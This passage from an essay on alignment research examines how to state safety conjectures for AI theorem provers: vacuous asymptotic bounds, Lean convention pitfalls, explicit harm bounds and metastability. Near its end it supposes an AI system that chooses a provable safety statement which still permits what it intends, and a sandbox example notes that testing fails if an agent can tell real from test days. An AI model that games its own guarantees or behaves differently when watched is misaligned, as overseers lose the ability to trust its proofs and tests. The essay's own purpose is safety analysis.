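Alignment theorems can use the same division of labour. A proof can show that a complicated system fails only if a simpler component does, and how much the risk grows, leaving people to test the component. The UK AISI's request for bounds that relate an adversary's power to the severity of the harm resembles a (t, q, ε) statement. Debate's polynomial bounds can hide losses as large as those in the Blum–Blum–Shub theorem.

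But cryptographers have attack games in which anyone can check who won, while alignment researchers have such games only for fragments of the problem and have no agreed definition of harm. Even a precise game can misrepresent the real system. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved that a method by which Bluetooth devices agree on a key was secure. His proof assumed that the devices checked both coordinates of a point on a curve, but real devices checked only one. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann used the unchecked coordinate to make two devices agree on a key of zero a quarter of the time.

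Cryptographers also have decades of data on attacks. The Blum–Blum–Shub analysis estimates the time to factor an n-bit number with a formula whose leading constant, 0.0028, comes from past factorization records. Nobody has comparable data on the prior weight of the true environment, or on how common dangerous predictors are among those training might produce. As UK AISI warned, tests on today's models may also be weak evidence about more capable ones.

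A cryptographer can compensate for a loose proof by lengthening the key, which adds a little computation for honest users and a great deal for attackers. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, a larger safety margin makes the honest side's work harder, because the exponential factor in the bound applies to the work of the estimator, the party that is supposed to catch lies.

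## How to state alignment conjectures for AI theorem provers

By late 2026, AI theorem provers had begun to settle large numbers of open problems. A researcher who states an alignment conjecture precisely now has a realistic chance of getting a proof or a counterexample. But the prover works on the statement as written, and changing a few words can turn an explicit bound into a limit guarantee, or into a statement that is true of every agent.

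### What AI theorem provers could do in late 2026

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an internal model it had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven per family, and that most results took around three hours of computing each.

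OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that the company revised 14 others, and that about 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people and AI systems write proofs that a small trusted core can check step by step. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems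 its model failed to solve.

Public tests count only proofs that Lean accepts. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) collects 1,000 unfinished proofs from 78 real Lean projects. The general-purpose models of January 2026 completed between 8 and 20 percent of them, with 32 attempts at each proof. Lean's automatic tactics, which don't use AI, completed 8.4 percent.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems. The collection includes a fixed test set of 100 open problems. The first low-budget runs solved none of them, but 17 have since been listed as solved, 13 with a formal proof. A second set contains 100 statements that are already solved or were never research problems. Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of these when it could use Lean while working.

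Someone who wants to state an alignment conjecture in Lean can build on existing definitions for some of the mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) cites Lean projects on statistical learning theory and reinforcement learning theory. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive, lists a "Formal Learning Theory Kernel". *ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) presents a library for economics and computation with a component on online algorithms and regret. One of the papers that Garg could only partly formalise still needs a proof that a stochastic form of gradient descent converges.

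### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of research-level statements on which the best AI agent's Lean code compiled in 61.8 percent of cases but matched the original meaning in only 11.2 percent. When Anthropic's Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians supplied the statement.

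Experts make these mistakes too. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problems. Claude Opus 5 scored 68 on a set of 100 statements, and an audit found that 14 of the 100 were unfaithful to their source. Of these, seven were still at least as hard as the originals, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. A formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős also contained an unintended assumption. An AI system proved the statement, and by luck its proof didn't use the assumption.

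Even when a formal proof establishes the right statement, it may not match the accompanying written proof. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down, took its formal statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that they differ. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. Such a mismatch would matter more for a theorem whose value lies in its constants, because the constants in the paper might not be the ones that Lean checked.

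*OEIS Open* (2026) points out that conjectures about integer sequences carry a fairly low risk of mistranslation because they involve little beyond whole numbers and elementary operations. An alignment conjecture carries a much higher risk because it needs formal definitions of an environment, a policy, an adviser and a harm, any of which may be wrong.

### Bounds that every agent satisfies

Suppose an agent makes one decision a second, and let H(n) be the number of harmful actions among its first n decisions. A natural conjecture is that there is a constant C such that H(n) ≤ C for every n. This could be true even if the smallest such C were 10^100, which would allow the agent to act harmfully every second for 10^100 seconds. If the author swaps the quantifiers and writes "for every n there is a constant C such that H(n) ≤ C", the statement is true of every agent, because C = n always works.

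Another natural conjecture is that H(n)/n is below 0.001 for all sufficiently large n. This is true even of an agent that does harm with every decision for its first hundred years and then does no more harm, because H(n)/n falls below 0.001 after about 100,000 years.

Mathlib, Lean's main library, makes asymptotic statements easy to write. Its standard definition of big-O does not specify the constant or the point from which the bound applies. A variant specifies the constant but still only requires the bound to hold eventually.

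Asking for a function instead of a constant can be just as empty. "There is a function f that gives the waiting time for each environment" follows from the fact that each environment has some waiting time, because Lean's usual logic lets us define f as that waiting time. The author therefore has to require that f be computable. It must also take a description of the environment as input and work for a whole class of environments. The waiting time for a single environment is one number, which some program can print, so requiring computability there would add nothing.

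Mathlib also has conventions that can reverse the meaning of a safety claim. It assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge. If a conjecture defines the total number of harms as a real-valued infinite sum, an agent that does harm at every step has a total of 0, so it satisfies "the total is at most ten". The usual definition of expected value also gives 0 when the expectation is infinite, so an agent whose expected number of harms is infinite can count as having none. Mathlib also has definitions that allow infinite values, which avoid this problem, but whoever states the conjecture has to know to use them.

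*Formal Conjectures* includes a defence against errors of this kind. More than a third of its statements are tests and basic facts meant to check the definitions, and AI systems regularly try both to prove and to disprove its open conjectures. A good test for an alignment conjecture would be to ask the AI theorem prover to show that obviously bad agents, such as one that always does harm, fail the condition. If it instead proves that a bad agent meets the condition, the statement is too weak.

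The same collection separates finding an answer from proving it. A question such as "what is the smallest n with this property?" has a placeholder that the solver must fill with a value. A conjectured bound can use a placeholder in the same way, so that the AI theorem prover has to find the constant. The answer should be a numeral or a simple formula, because otherwise the prover could fill the placeholder with "the smallest constant for which the theorem is true", which is a legitimate definition in Lean.

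### One conjecture at five strengths

The conjecture that an agent with an adviser rarely acts harmfully holds for an agent that lets its adviser make every decision. The conjecture therefore needs a second clause, for example that the share of decisions the agent refers to the adviser tends to zero. This clause can reasonably be a limit guarantee, because an agent that takes too long to become independent wastes the adviser's time, which is usually a smaller loss than the harm the first clause limits.

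The table gives five versions of the first clause. The figures in the table and the rest of this example are illustrative.

| Claim about harmful actions | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The harm rate H(n)/n tends to zero | Harm in a fixed share of decisions forever | Harm at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, about 17,700 times in ten years |
| The number of harms is finite | Harm at every square-numbered decision | Harm at each of the first 10^100 decisions |
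| A computable function of the environment bounds the number | Classes of environments where no program can calculate a bound | A function with astronomically large values |
| A formula with explicit constants bounds the number | Unknown constants | A formula that is vacuous for any realistic lifetime |
| A stated number applies to one deployment | More harm than that number, if the assumptions hold | Any amount of harm if they fail, or after the deployment ends |

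For the harm rate to tend to zero, the agent needs to learn from its adviser in every environment of the class, but it may learn at any speed. The class can therefore be very large.

An agent must learn fast enough to do harm only a finite number of times. If the nth decision is harmful with probability 1/n, independently of the others, the rate of harm tends to zero, but the agent will do harm infinitely often. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected total is about 1.6 harms. Requiring a finite number of harms is stronger than requiring the rate to tend to zero, but it doesn't always favour the safer agent in practice. It excludes the agent with probability 1/n, which is expected to do harm about 20 times in its first ten years, but can accept an agent whose every decision in that period is harmful. This is because the requirement, like the logical induction criterion, ignores any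 finite number of steps.

The computable bound needs a restriction on the environments. Suppose that environment i runs the ith computer program in the background. If the program halts after s steps, a fault appears, and for the next s steps everything the agent can do is harmful. If the program never halts, the fault never appears. Either way, the number of harms is finite. Now suppose a computable function f(i) bounded the number of harms in environment i. We could then run program i for f(i) steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would, because halting later would cause more than f(i) harms. This would solve the halting problem, so f cannot exist. The conjecture therefore has to exclude such environments, for example by allowing only a finite list.

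With a finite list, explicit constants are within reach. Suppose the agent has N hypotheses about which actions are harmful, and one of them is true. If the remaining hypotheses agree about a proposed action, the agent follows them. If they disagree, it asks the adviser k times whether the action is harmful, accepts the majority of the answers and discards every hypothesis that contradicts it. Each disagreement removes at least one hypothesis, so there are at most N − 1 of them. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority to exp(−0.32k). The chance that any majority is ever wrong is then at most δ if

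k ≥ ln(N/δ) / 0.32.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never acts harmfully, and it asks at most (N − 1)·k questions in total.

For a particular deployment, let N = 1,024 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The agent asks 65 questions per disagreement and at most 66,495 in total. The chance that it does any harm over ten years and 315 million decisions is at most one in a million.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that in one disputed case out of a thousand, the adviser gives the same wrong answer all 65 times. With up to 1,023 disputes, the chance that the agent accepts at least one wrong answer can reach 64 percent. To use the theorem, the developer would have to measure how often the adviser repeats an error in this way and know that the true hypothesis is on the list.

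The explicit version doesn't automatically imply the limit versions. With k fixed at 65, the agent still has a chance of up to one in a million of discarding the true hypothesis, and it might then do harm forever, so the theorem doesn't show that its harm rate tends to zero with probability 1. The theorem has the form "for every δ there is an agent", but the limit versions require a single agent that works for every δ. An author who wants both has to put "there is an agent" before "for every δ" in the conjecture.

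### When no computable rate exists

Sometimes the author cannot ask for a rate of convergence because none is computable, as with Specker's sequence. The author can still ask for metastability, a finite form of convergence. Terence Tao popularised the idea under that name in the late 2000s, though logicians had known it since Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s.

In a convergent sequence, the terms eventually stay within any given ε of each other forever. Metastability replaces "forever" with a finite range set by a function g, chosen in advance, with g(n) at least n. For every ε and every g, there must be some n such that the terms from n to g(n) stay within ε of each other. A rate of metastability is a bound on this n that depends only on ε and g.

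Suppose a sequence never decreases and always lies between 0 and 1. Let ε be 0.1 and g(n) be 2n + 1. Applying g repeatedly from 0 gives 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511 and 1,023, which mark out ten periods. If the sequence rose by more than 0.1 in each period, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. So every such sequence, including Specker's, changes by at most 0.1 between n and 2n + 1 for some n ≤ 511.

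The bound depends strongly on g. If we want only 1,000 steps of stability, some n no later than 9,000 is suitable. If we want stability from n to 2^n, the starting points are 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and so on, and the tenth is too large to write without a tower of exponents.

Metastability for all g is equivalent to convergence. If a sequence did not converge, then for some ε every n would have a later time by which the sequence had moved by more than ε. If g(n) is that time, metastability fails for this g because no n satisfies it. This g may be impossible to compute, which is why a simple bound for every g doesn't yield a computable rate of convergence.

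A rate of metastability doesn't identify the stable period, but choosing a period at random partly solves this. If we divide the first million steps of the rising sequence into 1,000 equal periods, the sequence can rise by more than 0.1 in at most nine of them, so a period picked at random is stable with probability at least 99.1 percent. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a mistake bound of ten. Suppose the developer runs it in a sandbox and secretly picks one day out of 1,000 on which its actions take effect. At most ten days contain a harmful action, so the chosen day is free of harm with probability at least 99 percent. But this gives the developer only one day of real use, and the method fails if the agent can tell that day from the others.

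Proof mining systematically extracts such bounds from proofs that don't state them. Ulrich Kohlenbach and his collaborators have proved general theorems guaranteeing that computable bounds can be extracted from a large class of proofs in analysis, including proofs by contradiction. For many convergence theorems, the bound is a rate of metastability. It often doesn't depend on the particular space or starting point, so it is also uniform.

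Recent work has brought the method closer to learning theory. *A Quantitative Robbins–Siegmund Theorem* (Morenikeji Neri and Thomas Powell, 2024) derives a rate of metastability for the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, a widely used tool for proving that randomised optimisation algorithms converge. Convergence proofs that rely on the theorem can therefore yield finite bounds.

AI systems have done similar work without the logical machinery. In *Mathematical Research with GPT-5* (2025), Charles-Philippe Diez, Luís da Maia and Ivan Nourdin asked the model for explicit rates for a recent theorem that certain random quantities converge to a normal distribution. It produced them, but only after the researchers pointed out an error that would have invalidated the proof. Later, GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound from T^(2/3) to √T after being given their notes. In both cases people already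 had a proof, which suggests asking an AI theorem prover for a limit guarantee first, then giving it that proof and asking for a rate.

### What it costs to demand numbers

Finite bounds usually need narrower assumptions. The agent with 1,024 hypotheses has an explicit bound because its designer wrote down a list that includes the true hypothesis, which nobody can do for the real world. An author under pressure to give a finite bound may choose a setting where one is easy to prove but the original problem doesn't arise.

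Requiring explicit bounds can also exclude useful results. A requirement for a computable convergence rate would have ruled out logical induction, and researchers would have missed the discovery that one reasoner can have all of logical induction's properties at once. If an AI theorem prover fails to prove an explicit bound, that doesn't show whether the idea is wrong, the constant is too small, or the search was too short.

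Explicit constants depend on choices that have nothing to do with the agent. The 65 questions per disagreement come from Hoeffding's inequality, and a sharper standard inequality reduces them to 39. If a conjecture sets the limit at 50, only the proof with the sharper inequality meets it. Such numbers may reflect the proof more than the system, as the looseness of many reductions in cryptography shows. They can also make readers too confident, because "one in a million" looks like a measurement, even though a small change in the assumption about the adviser turned it into 64 percent.

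Some assumptions may turn out to be false. The hardness result for Littlestone's dimension assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about logic puzzles. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. If the disproof is correct, the theorem is still valid, but its premise is false, so it no longer shows that anything is hard.

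Leaving the numbers out also causes problems, and automated search makes them worse. A human mathematician asked for an efficient learner understands why efficiency is wanted, but an AI theorem prover may return anything that meets the definition. If a conjecture requires only polynomial running time and an average regret that tends to zero, the prover can return the postponed learner that Kosoy and Pathak deliberately excluded, and Lean will accept the proof.

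A limit guarantee doesn't help a developer choose between two systems or decide how long to test one. If the theorem gives no convergence rate, no amount of successful testing shows that the system has run long enough for the guaranteed behavior to begin.

### Limits first or bounds first

Some researchers would start with guarantees that hold in the limit. They can argue that this is the easiest way to learn whether a goal is achievable at all. A limit guarantee also leaves open how the agent works, while an explicit bound tends to fix the details too early. The UK AI Security Institute, which made asymptotic guarantees a main goal, plans to combine them with experimental evidence. A proof of convergence may also contain a finite bound that researchers can extract later through proof mining.

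The case for starting with finite bounds is that they help researchers decide what to work on. Bellare complained that theorists who left the numbers inside their proofs had no reason to improve them. Researchers noticed the factor of 2^(2q) in prover-estimator debate only because Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote out the bound, and now know which part of the protocol to change. In Kosoy's programme, researchers also start with bounds, but they make unrealistic assumptions at first and try to remove them one at a time.

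The two sides disagree less about conjectures for AI theorem provers than about how people should spend their careers, because an attempt may take only a few hours of computing. An author can submit several versions at once. *Formal Conjectures* does this for ordinary mathematics. For example, it can list a general conjecture about Hadamard matrices together with the cases up to k = 166, which are solved, and k = 167, the first open one. If the author words an alignment conjecture so that each version implies the weaker ones, proving the strongest or disproving the weakest settles them all. If the system proves the limit version but not the version with a computable bound, the author can ask it to prove that no computable bound exists. Such a proof would show that getting a computable bound requires different assumptions.

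Submitting every version doesn't settle which result a developer should rely on. The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) faced this question when it set out to provide quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. It first asked for sound bounds on the probability of harm, which are never below the true probability in the world model being used. It later widened this aim to include estimates that are only asymptotically correct, which approach the true probability as computation increases.

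Suppose a power grid has 10,000 lines in a ring, each line fails independently on a given day with probability one in 100,000, and a blackout happens only if two neighbouring lines fail together. A blackout requires at least one failure, so adding up the lines' failure probabilities gives a sound bound of 10 percent. That is far too high to be useful, since the true probability is about one in a million. Simulating a million days gives an estimate that converges to the truth, but there is a 37 percent chance that the simulation contains no blackout and the estimate is zero, which is too low to be safe. Proving that only neighbouring pairs matter gives a sound bound of one in a million, but for a real grid that proof could be very hard.

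ARIA's change is reasonable for systems where every sound bound anyone can prove is close to 100 percent. But it gives up the original aim's distinctive property, that a bound remains valid however little computation went into it. A conjecture could keep part of that property by requiring an estimate with a stated margin of error at a stated amount of computation.

### Who chooses the statement

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate an AI system's alignment research. They can test some of it by experiment and check some of it with formal methods. He argues that conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because neither check applies, so people have to judge the arguments themselves. He suggests using the research that is easier to check to gather evidence about when AI systems can be trusted with the rest.

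On this division, proving an alignment theorem is among the easiest tasks to hand over to an AI, since Lean can catch a false step even from a careless or dishonest system. Choosing the theorem is conceptual work. Lean cannot check whether "harm" is defined correctly, whether the class of environments resembles the world, or whether a guarantee in the limit is good enough.

Some workflows already check theorem statements separately from proofs. In Zhang and colleagues' system, people supply the target theorems, and a reviewing agent that cannot edit the file compares each formal statement with its source before any proving starts. This guards against what Zhang and colleagues call "a valid but wrong theorem". Garg puts a paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file, so that a person can check them without reading the rest of the proof, which may exceed a hundred thousand lines.

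Other projects may instead be letting the model choose the questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its model answered, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. In pure mathematics, an odd choice of question wastes some readers' time. An AI system that wrote its own safety conjectures could choose a version that it can prove correctly but that still permits what it intends to do.
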